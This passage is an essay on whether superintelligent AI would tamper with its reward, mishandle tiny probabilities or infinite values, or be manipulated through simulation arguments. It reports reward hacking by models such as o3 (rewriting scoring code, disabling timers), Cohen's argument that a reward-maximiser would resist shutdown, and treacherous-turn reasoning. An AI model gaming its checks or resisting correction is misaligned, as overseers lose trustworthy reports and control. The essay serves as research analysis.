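An agent that earns 0.9 by honest work will switch when it is about 91 percent sure of the box, and it can become surer by exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of ideal learning agents, includes a grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on this tile can replace all its later rewards with a number of about 10^16, far more than it could earn by the rules. Greater ability matters because a weak agent may never discover the tile or understand what it does.

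Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, people reward an AI when they see an apricot on a plate. The AI could get the reward by putting an apricot there, making a fake one, seizing the reward button, or altering its own sensor. An AI whose goal is the reward has reason to take whichever route is easiest, but one whose goal is an apricot on the plate has no reason to press the button, because it can predict that pressing it produces no apricot.

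So a superintelligence that cares about the world would probably not wirehead, but one that cares about a signal probably would if it could. The first kind is difficult to build. Hibbard acknowledges that his approach has no simple mathematical expression for such a utility function. A reward is easy to define because it is a number that arrives at an input, whereas an apricot has to be identified within a model that the machine learned for itself.

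Stuart Armstrong raises a further doubt in *Superintelligence and wireheading*, where he imagines an AI with separate parts for predicting outcomes, valuing them and choosing between them. The AI as a whole cares about the world, but the choosing part just picks whatever the valuing part rates highest. If the choosing part became far more capable than the rest, it might pick actions that cause the valuing part to give inflated ratings later, or even rewire it. This would be a case of what Yudkowsky calls revving into the red. One commenter objected that the choosing part only has to make a good choice now, and asked why anyone would train it to raise future ratings. That objection seems right for a part that simply compares numbers, but it is less reassuring if developers have trained the part over long chains of decisions.

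### Why a system might guard its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, agree with Menezes that an advanced reward-maximiser would seize control of its own reward, but expect it to remain very active afterwards.

Their thought experiment assumes that the AI's makers have a magic box, which displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the AI as its reward. The AI has to work out what it is being rewarded for. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads, and both explanations fit everything the AI has seen. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the AI rejects the first explanation and sets out to maximise the number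 the camera reads.

People could still take the paper away or switch the machine off. In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host asked why the AI would not just edit the memory cell that holds its reward, since that must be easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it might, but it would also have to keep people from shutting down the computer. It would always prefer to cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, just as Bostrom's machine always prefers to count its paperclips again. It would therefore use all the energy it could get to protect its reward, even against comets, and people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible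 with humanity's survival.

How much an agent gains from guarding its reward depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that it already gets the maximum reward of 1 at each step, and that people have a chance p of shutting it down after each step. Its future is then worth

1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.5, the agent gives little weight to anything beyond the next few steps. Its future is worth 2 if it is safe and 1.98 if p is 1 percent, so it has almost nothing to gain by fighting people. With γ = 0.9999, a safe future is worth 10,000 and one with the same 1 percent risk is worth about 99. Menezes's example doesn't show this difference because his machine gets infinity in one step and has nothing to lose after that.

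Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of testing those hypotheses.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the explanation that its makers intended.
4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
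5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some way of taking control of its reward exists.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest for that control.

Several of these assumptions can fail. The third fails for a program that only plays chess, because "winning earns reward" is a much simpler explanation than one that involves a planet, a computer and a scoring system. A short-sighted agent violates the fourth, since even a quick experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents, risk-averse agents and agents that imitate people as possible remedies, though they have concerns about each. Short-sighted agents are limited because the most useful tasks often require long plans.

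Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raises a deeper objection, that "reward is not the optimization target". Training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to earn reward, but the trained system need not want reward or know that it exists. Hear This Idea's host compared this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, which makes the dogs better at a trick over the generations without any of them learning that they are being selected. Cohen replied that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing. He also doubts that any system could earn far more reward than every human without trying to. His reply is fairly strong for systems that keep receiving a score while they work, but weaker for a model whose training has ended, since it no longer receives any reward it could seize.

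Even if Turner's objection is right, it may not make people much safer. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that a system with a goal other than reward would still have a reason to take control of the process that could change that goal.

### Tampering in trained models

Africa and Ting tested whether training would produce wireheading when a model could set its own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit sums, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in a sentence. In one setup, each model graded its own answers and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. When Llama's reward was its own grade for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 in a third setup, which used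 an outside reward and no self-grading.

The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Overconfidence therefore explains a good part of the result. The experiment also let the models set their own reward, so they didn't have to discover a way to tamper with it. Still, the experiment shows that training can reinforce wireheading in systems far less capable than a person.

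More capable models find their own ways to tamper with how they are scored. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already worked out, then disabled the timer. In another task, it replaced the scoring code with a version that always reported success. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and over 43 times as often on a second set, where it could usually see the whole scoring function. When METR asked it afterwards whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On one task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference.

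In these cases, o3 really did attack the measure of success, and it could tell that this was unwanted. But METR points out that the model gets no reward in its tests. Most likely, o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing it on tasks that looked similar. That is quite different from working out where its reward comes from and planning to secure it.

Tests show large differences in how often models cheat. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5 percent of the tasks, to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which sets long engineering tasks, found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models, or 1.3 percent. A model in the middle of the ranking had the highest rate, 5.3 percent. On hard coding problems, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found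 that nearly every model it tested tried to find the answer, first by searching the project's history for the official fix and then, in some cases, by searching the whole file system for hidden tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in 21 games and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

So far, the most capable models do not tamper the most, as we would expect if intelligence alone led to tampering. How developers train a model seems to matter more. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that even deliberately producing the behaviour in Qwen 3 models, through reinforcement learning with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, was harder than expected.

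Lenat's cure also still works. No attempt to tamper with the grader in *OWE-Bench* raised a score, because the final check used a clean copy of the code that the models could not change. In Menezes's terms, today's models are below the protection limit, at least where people have designed the protection carefully. This is little evidence of what a system above that limit would do. A lack of attempts is also weak evidence against Cohen's argument, because the agent it describes would have the same reason to wait as a machine planning a treacherous turn.

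Low rates of cheating are also hard to interpret because a model may have learned to cheat in ways developers cannot detect. METR warns that this could happen if developers penalise every hack they do detect.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closest to testing whether a model wants reward. It gave successive training versions of o3 an instruction, along with a hint that a different answer would earn reward. Later versions followed the hint more often than earlier ones. They did so even when the hint was in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, and sometimes when the instructions called this misaligned. When the hint was labelled "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", they did not pursue it. When told that a person would review any violation, the last version sometimes reasoned that this was a bluff. OpenAI also found that explicit reasoning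 about reward increased during this part of o3's training, which came before any safety training. The released model followed the hints less often.

The test did not show whether the model sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The difference affects how dangerous the model is. A model that wants only the reward for its current task is short-sighted and, by Cohen's own reasoning, has little to gain from fighting people for control. A model that seeks reward so that training will leave some other goal intact could be preparing a treacherous turn. The two models may give the same answers in a test like this one.

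## Could reasoning about extreme or final questions wreck its decisions?

A machine that cares about the world, and so does not tamper with its reward, still has to decide what to do. A more capable machine can consider more possibilities. This usually helps, but with some goals and some ways of assigning probabilities, its decisions get worse the longer it thinks. A weaker machine with the same design may avoid the problem only because it stops sooner.

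### Adding up strange possibilities

Suppose a machine lists hypotheses about what a certain action would lead to, starting with the most ordinary. It gives the k-th hypothesis a probability of 2^−k, so the list runs 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the probabilities add up to 1. The stakes rise as the hypotheses get stranger, and under the k-th one the action is worth 3^k. That hypothesis adds

2^−k × 3^k = 1.5^k

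to the action's expected utility. Each term is 1.5 times the last, so the total grows without limit and the action has no finite expected utility. A real machine has to stop somewhere, but stopping doesn't help much:

| Hypotheses considered | Expected utility so far | Share from the last ten | Combined probability of the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 10,000 | 98% | About 1 in 1,000 |
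| 50 | About 1.9 billion | 98% | About 1 in 1.1 trillion |

After 50 hypotheses, the machine's decision rests almost entirely on things it thinks will not happen. The problem is worse if the action is harmful under the odd-numbered hypotheses and helpful under the even-numbered ones. The running total then goes −1.5, 0.75, −2.6, 2.4, −5.2, and the decision depends on whether the machine stops at an odd or an even number.

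*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) turns this into a story in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^^3 is already a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that require longer programs to describe. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the enormous size of the threat barely lowers its probability.

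*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a dialogue named after Yudkowsky's post, uses smaller numbers. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that refusing might be just as likely to save those people, so the two possibilities cancel out. They cancel only if the probabilities are exactly equal, because even a tiny difference is enormous when multiplied by 3^^^^3. An exact match is unlikely, since people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. A person would dismiss the mugger's claim, but Yudkowsky worried that a machine built to follow the calculation would have no reason to see the result as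 a mistake.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will change it, rather than on magical powers. A machine can also think of such hypotheses by itself, without a mugger. In the most alarming version, from Turchin and Denkenberger, a well-meaning AI decides that a small probability of infinite human suffering in the future justifies killing everyone now.

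### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that the problem does not depend on a conveniently chosen list of hypotheses. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, assumes three things:

- The machine gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has observed so far.
- Those probabilities do not shrink too fast. Some computable function supplies a positive lower bound for each of them.
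- The utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any action the machine has not yet tried does not converge. If the utility function is computable, expected utilities converge only when the function is bounded, meaning that every outcome scores between some fixed minimum and maximum.

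The proof relies on some short programs producing numbers too large for any computable formula to match. As a result, the stakes outweigh the improbability in infinitely many terms of the sum. Each of those terms has size 1 or more, so the sum cannot converge.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to a machine that interacts repeatedly with its surroundings. If its utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the machine perceives, which de Blanc calls philosophically questionable. He compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of about your family. The theorem therefore would not cover a machine that used Hibbard's remedy for wireheading, a utility function defined over the world, though de Blanc thought the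 argument might extend to some such functions. He also suggests considering fewer hypotheses, using a utility function that no computer can calculate or, most simply, using a bounded utility function.

The theorem describes an ideal, since no real machine considers every computable hypothesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a strict utility maximiser would face so many possible sequences of steps that it is extremely unlikely ever to be capable of exterminating humanity. Chess programs face the same problem and cope by ignoring most of the possibilities, so this argument is not very reassuring. More importantly, today's language models do not have an explicit utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the utility maximiser as one of two models of an AI agent, and notes that nobody has yet defined "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in a real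 system.

### What the repairs cost

Pascal can easily refuse the mugger if his utility function is bounded. If nothing can be worth more to him than a million happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, or about nine microseconds. The economist Robert Aumann argued that people's utilities must be bounded anyway. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, he reasoned that if utilities were unbounded, then however bad the odds, some prize would make a gamble better than a long and happy life.

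The cost appears when the stakes are high. Suppose a machine values N happy lives at

N / (N + 10 billion)

which can never reach 1. A trillion happy lives score 0.9901, and a quadrillion score 0.99999. This machine would turn down a 99 percent chance of a quadrillion happy lives in order to keep a certain trillion. Its choices would also depend on places it cannot affect. If no other happy lives exist, eight billion people on Earth add 0.44 to its score. If a trillion happy lives already exist in some distant galaxy, the same eight billion add about 0.00008.

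Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that some cost of this sort is unavoidable. Imagine that you are certain to get something very good. Someone offers to multiply the prize by a thousand if you accept a chance 1 percent smaller than the one you have. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After about 3,700 trades, your chance is below 1 in 10 quadrillion, and you have in effect accepted the mugger's offer. There are three ways to respond:

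- A *reckless* theory accepts the whole series, and so gives up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast.
- A *timid* theory refuses at some point, and so passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves of each trade but not of the series, so it can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday versions of the first two. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate tomorrow's lottery win. Philosophers call the reckless view *fanaticism*, and some defend it because of the drawbacks of the alternatives. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines two such defences, one of which relies on the strange dependence on distant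 places in the example above.

For a machine, timidity is probably the least harmful of the three. Most people would be glad if a superintelligence refused to risk a good future for a chance at a bigger one. But a bounded utility function doesn't make a machine safe. In Bostrom's example, a machine designed to make exactly 32 paperclips has a bounded utility function and still gathers resources without end.

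The other popular repair is to ignore any probability below some threshold. This works badly for small risks that recur. Suppose that each car journey carries a 1 in 10 million chance of death and that a machine ignores anything below 1 in a million. It will never have a reason to fasten a seatbelt, although over 50,000 journeys the risk adds up to about 1 in 200. The machine could assess all the journeys together, but then someone has to decide which risks to group, and that choice determines what the machine ignores. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to dismiss long-shot projects to protect the far future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

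The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more targeted rule, a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of any hypothesis in proportion to the number of people whose fate you would control if it were true. Few people can ever decide the fate of billions, so you are probably not one of them. According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the rule could also penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. This would be a serious fault in a superintelligence, which might really control the fate of billions.

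### Adding to an infinite total

Infinite quantities cause problems even for decisions that involve no gamble. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers a world with infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, each good or bad by at least some fixed amount. People can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and adding a finite number to an infinite one leaves it unchanged. If the right act is the one that most increases the world's total happiness, then ending world hunger and causing a famine rank equally. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis". Using average happiness instead doesn't help, because a finite change can't shift the average of infinitely many lives either.

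The universe may well be infinite. Bostrom thought the cosmological evidence made this likely, and *On infinite ethics* treats the idea that we share the universe with infinitely many observers as a live hypothesis. The problem arises even if an infinite universe is merely possible, since any fraction of an infinite value is still infinite. A person can escape Pascal's original wager by admitting that they do not want heaven infinitely much, but a machine whose goal is to maximize a total cannot escape this way. If that total is the number of paperclips in the universe, and the universe is infinite, there are probably infinitely many already.

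An easy change to the machine's goal solves most of this problem. The machine can compare two worlds place by place instead of comparing their totals. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan worked out rules of this kind. Roughly, one world is better if it contains more value over some finite set of places and still does however many more places we add. Ending a famine makes some lives better and leaves the infinitely many distant ones as they were, so it counts as an improvement.

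The rule fails when each world is better in infinitely many places. Bostrom compares an immortal's wellbeing, day by day, in two possible lives:

- 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …
- 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

If you add up the days in order, the first life is ahead from the fourth day on. But if the numbers belong to different people, who have no natural order, you can count three people from the odd positions for every one from the even positions. Each group of four then adds 11 to the first world and 12 to the second, so the second world is ahead, though nobody's life has changed.

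Another repair is to discount the future. At 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a 20,000th of a life today, and the total stays finite if the number of lives does not grow too fast. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) discusses discounting as one strategy against paralysis. But discounting conflicts with the view that people matter equally whenever they live. A machine could also count only the effects of its own actions. *On infinite ethics* notes that the speed of light and the growth of entropy probably keep those effects finite. But a machine that gives any weight to the chance of an infinite effect may pursue that chance at the expense of everything else, which is fanaticism again.

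### When a better theory drops the terms of the goal

A machine's goal is defined in terms of things the machine believes exist, and it may stop believing in them as it learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being a reasoner's inventory of what exists. In his example, a machine that knows only classical physics is meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. It cannot plan until it works out what its goal means in the new theory.

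De Blanc proposes a rule for translating the goal and tests it on a very small case. A machine believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The rule looks for a two-way translation between the machine's old and new theories of the corridor, so that each reproduces the other's predictions about how moves change the machine's position and what its sensors will show. The search found several imperfect answers, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best. That answer matched the old right-hand end to the new one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The machine therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as intended.

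De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also matches theories by their predictions, which may have little to do with why people wanted the goal. This matters little for temperature, since people went on using thermostats after switching to quantum physics, but it could matter a great deal for a goal such as protecting people if a new theory of minds split "person" into several things that had always gone together. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that comes to believe in an afterlife and, still pursuing people's happiness, kills them to send them to paradise.

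The machine could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its own perceptions, because it would still have perceptions under any new theory. But such a machine has reason to tamper with what it perceives, as the delusion box showed.

### Can an idea make a machine stop?

Turchin and Denkenberger use the phrase "philosophical landmines" for ideas that could make an AI halt, loop forever or become dangerous. Their main example is the AI that works through Hume's argument and finds its goal arbitrary. In their other examples, an AI trying to make people immortal notices that the universe will end and gives up, an AI doubts that it exists, or an AI decides that it is probably in a simulation. They credit the idea to the computer engineer Wei Dai, but the post they cite does not contain the phrase. *LW4EA Philosophical Landmines* reprints part of a post by a different writer, who coined "philosophical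 landmine" for remarks such as "how can you really say what's true?" that make people stop thinking.

Even if Hume's argument is sound and every goal is arbitrary, it gives a machine no reason to stop, because stopping would be an arbitrary goal too. A machine that maximises expected utility needs a ranking of outcomes, but as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, any ranking will do. The procedure does not check whether the ranking is justified. The machine would halt only if it also had a rule against acting on goals it cannot justify, and someone would have to build that rule in or train it in by accident.

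Some designs do come close to having such a rule. A machine might be unsure what is valuable and try to find out, as when its makers tell it to do whatever people would want after long reflection. Suppose that it gives probability q to the view that nothing matters and 1 − q to some ordinary goal G. If nothing matters, every action has the same value, which can be set to 0. So

expected value of an action = q × 0 + (1 − q) × (its value according to G)

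and the best action is the one G recommends, even if q is 99.9 percent. Only complete certainty that nothing matters would leave every action tied. A machine of this kind should treat nihilism as irrelevant to its choices.

Real systems are more complicated than this. A language model learns from human writing, which includes plenty of despair, so it might imitate a person who has lost all sense of purpose even if it has no rule about justification. A system with several motives might also discard the ones it could not defend and keep the rest. If it dropped its concern for people and kept its interest in surviving, it would become dangerous instead of inert. Nobody has shown that a capable system would do either, and this failure seems the least likely in this section.

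### More exposure or more skill?

A superintelligence would meet more of these problems than people do. It might also be better at solving them, but Dai doubts that anyone should count on that. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai (2013) observes that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their major problems, while the design of a powerful AI builds in answers to many of them, perhaps permanently. He worried more that designers would find wrong answers and believe them than that they would find none. He notes that Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory both looked right at first but turned out to be incomplete. Theorists are still repairing them. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine hypotheses that predict the world only up to a certain point, and ask whether an ideal agent should treat the missing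 predictions after that point as a chance of death or as total ignorance.

Yudkowsky replied to Dai that the true answers to hard philosophical questions probably fit on a page once people clear up the confusion. Christiano thought designers could avoid most of the questions by building machines that pursue what people would have wanted after thinking for longer, or that leave people in control to decide later. Dai answered that "thinking for longer" and "in control" are also hard to define, and that developers who skip this work will move faster than those who do it.

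AI's recent record doesn't settle this question, because its clearest successes are in fields where someone can check the answer. A computer can verify a proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a theory of value. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's skill at philosophy will inevitably lag behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science.

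Skill also helps only if the system regards the bizarre conclusion as a problem. Yudkowsky could not say exactly what was wrong with paying the mugger, but he was more confident that it was wrong than he was in the theory that implied he should pay. A strict maximiser has no separate judgement to check the theory against. It would use its extra intelligence to find stranger hypotheses with higher stakes, and would count that as an improvement. A system that has learned from human judgement probably does have such a check, and could use its intelligence to find the faulty assumption. So the danger depends less on the system's intelligence than on whether anything in it can overrule the calculation.

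## Could it be manipulated by minds it only imagines?

A superintelligence could consider strange hypotheses about other superintelligences in distant galaxies or other universes. Pascal's mugger had to threaten his victim in person, but a distant mind might influence a machine without sending any message, because a machine that can predict what the distant mind would do may change its own behaviour in response. This is speculative, and some of the people who developed the idea doubt that it matters much in practice.

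### Changing the most likely explanation

Hibbard's remedy for wireheading was to give the machine a goal about the world instead of a goal about a signal. In Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky describes a way to attack some goals of that kind. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers really want. It senses only keystrokes, so it has to infer who caused them and what those people want. The attack has four steps:

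1. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of the AI's situation, including the keystrokes.
2. The local AI works out that this is probably happening. It cannot tell from the inside whether it is the original or a copy.
3. If copies greatly outnumber originals, the most probable cause of the keystrokes is a simulation, whose "programmers" want whatever the distant superintelligence decides they want.
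4. The AI does what those programmers want, even if it is in fact the original.

The two minds exchange nothing, and the harm comes entirely from the local AI's own beliefs. The distant superintelligence could still gain, because the copies would use few resources compared with those it could control in all the space the local AI might one day settle. It would gain even more if the local AI believed in copies that did not exist, but a local AI with a good enough model of the distant one would not be fooled.

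The attack should work by default if three conditions hold. First, the AI reasons about what causes its sensations, including the possibility that it is a copy. Second, it expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use a *logical decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if its choice also determines what any accurate model of it will predict. Third, a change in the AI's beliefs can redirect its goal.

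The second condition requires an intelligent victim. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* points out that an AI is safe from this manipulation to the extent that it cannot model a distant superintelligence or consider logical decision theories. Today's chatbots can summarise the argument, but that is far easier than predicting a particular superintelligence well enough for it to gain anything from being predicted.

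### Original or copy?

The attack relies on the same reasoning as Bostrom's *simulation argument*. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people like us, most people with experiences like ours live in simulations. How seriously an AI should take this depends on how it reasons about its own place in the world.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 percent chance that someone runs 10,000 copies of its situation and a 99 percent chance that nobody runs any. One rule multiplies the probability of each world by the number of observers in the AI's position there, including the original. The world without copies gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the world with copies gets 0.01 × 10,001, or about 100. By this rule, the AI should be about 99 percent sure that it is a copy.

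A rival rule keeps each world's probability fixed and divides it among the observers in that world. The world with copies keeps its 1 percent, and nearly all of that goes to the copies, so under this rule the AI should put the chance that it is a copy at about 1 percent.

| Chance that someone runs copies | Number of copies | Chance of being a copy, weighting by observers | Chance of being a copy, without weighting |
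|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 1% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 99.99% | 90% |

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. If the AI weights by observers, a distant mind can make it almost certain that it is a copy by being the sort of mind that would run enough of them. Without the weighting, extra copies make almost no difference. But the last row shows that leaving out the weighting doesn't protect an AI that already thinks someone probably runs copies. Yudkowsky expects that distant superintelligences would run them, because simulating an AI at such an early stage would take very little of their computing power.

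In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano replied that an AI that gives every observer equal weight has failed to learn properly. An AI that took the simulation idea only moderately seriously might make a few mistakes, which people could correct. One that was 99.999 percent sure could make tens of thousands, but Christiano hoped it would learn the general lesson by the hundredth time it wrongly expected to be in a simulation. Yudkowsky asked whether the belief would be a mistake at all if a distant mind really was running a million copies. If the belief were true, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave it in place.

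Learning from experience has another difficulty. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's point that the simulators could interfere with some copies, stop them, and start new copies from the point the untouched original has reached. A long uneventful past would then be no evidence against a simulation. Wyeth thinks an AI would eventually learn that nobody was going to interfere, because the moments that stand out as crucial become rarer. But it would learn slowly, and fear of the simulators might influence it for many years.

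### Minds inside the shortest programs

Christiano made a related argument in 2016 about the *universal prior*, the set of starting probabilities that Solomonoff induction uses. A program that fits the data so far and is L bits long gets a weight of

2^−L

so each extra bit halves the weight, while the time a program takes to run makes no difference. Christiano argued that this prior is "malign", because minds living inside some of the programs could steer its predictions.

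*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with a machine that predicts what a person will type next. One program that could make the prediction simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and picks out the typing, which might take less code because the start of the universe may be easier to describe than a room full of objects. A third simulates a different, simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve and then simulate ours. If the third program is the shortest, those beings control the prediction. They could predict the typing correctly for years, so that their program keeps its weight, and then give a false prediction when it helps them most. The beings devise this plan themselves, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

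Such a universe may need very little code. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading out predictions might fit in about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, he thinks an AI making an important decision would have at least a million bytes of observations to explain.

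The beings also have an advantage over an honest program because they only need to predict well where someone is using the prior for something important. Xu guesses that this lets them ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand of the decisions made there, which is equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter. An honest program needs many bits to pick out one keyboard on one planet.

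People have raised several objections:

- **The cost may be too high.** Simulating other universes takes computing power that the beings could use for things they value more. Xu replies that they pay this cost roughly once and could gain influence over many universes, but he accepts that nobody knows how the sum comes out.
- **The beings don't know where to write.** In the exchange under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen argues that nothing inside a simulated universe shows which part of it the program reads out, so the beings can only guess. Christiano answers that they can write the same message in many places at once, while whoever installed an ordinary camera was not trying to be read at all.
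- **Rival manipulators may cancel out.** Beings in different universes want different things. But since every extra bit halves a program's weight, the simplest universe might outweigh all the others. Christiano also thinks rivals might strike bargains early on to avoid wasting resources.
- **Nobody can use the universal prior.** The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), points out that no program can compute it, so the beings cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute. But practical methods have to favour fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe before its first prediction is extremely slow. One commenter replied that rough knowledge could be enough. An expert on a panel of ten can guess what will make a government trust one adviser over another without building a copy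 of the government.

The last objection seems the most serious for real systems. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that versions of the universal prior built on different machines converge as data accumulates, but computable approximations of it do not always converge. A result about the ideal prior therefore may not apply to a machine that someone could build. Xu discusses a "speed prior", which penalises long running times and might give slow universes much less weight. However, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that even very fast programs could be malign.

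Reviewing Xu's article, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the problem extends beyond the universal prior to any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and takes its own observations as the thing to explain. Such an AI has to explain why it is looking out of one particular robot's camera and not, say, from the middle of a star. One simple explanation is that someone is simulating this robot because its decisions matter. Kosoy thought a robust defence would probably require a design in which the AI does not treat its own observations as the starting point.

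Wyeth used to reject the argument and now finds it "not obviously logically flawed". He compares it to a proof of God's existence from the fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock. He also points out how much the manipulation requires: the manipulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and that life must have plenty of computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question bears on AI alignment. This assessment seems about right, because the argument is a good reason not to trust the universal prior as a model of perfect reasoning but weak evidence about systems that do not search through programs containing whole universes.

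### Could simulations protect people?

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that a friendly AI could use the same trick in people's favour, by running simulations to influence an unfriendly one. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, develops this into a detailed proposal. Suppose that humanity, or a similar civilisation, builds a superintelligence safely and settles a large part of the universe. The civilisation then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and leaves the people there alive and free, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on.

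An AI that takes over our world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. To earn the reward, it would have to change its own code so that it could never harm people, and do so before becoming intelligent enough to find out. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible and puts probability p on being in such a simulation. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if it is not, so it should spare them if

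10p > 1 − p

which means a p above about 9 percent. The choice of rule matters here too. In the earlier example, an AI that weights by observers would be 99 percent sure that it was a copy and would accept the deal. An AI that did not would put p at 1 percent and would want more than 99 planets. Matolcsi expects the simulators to adjust the payment and the number of simulations to make the offer attractive.

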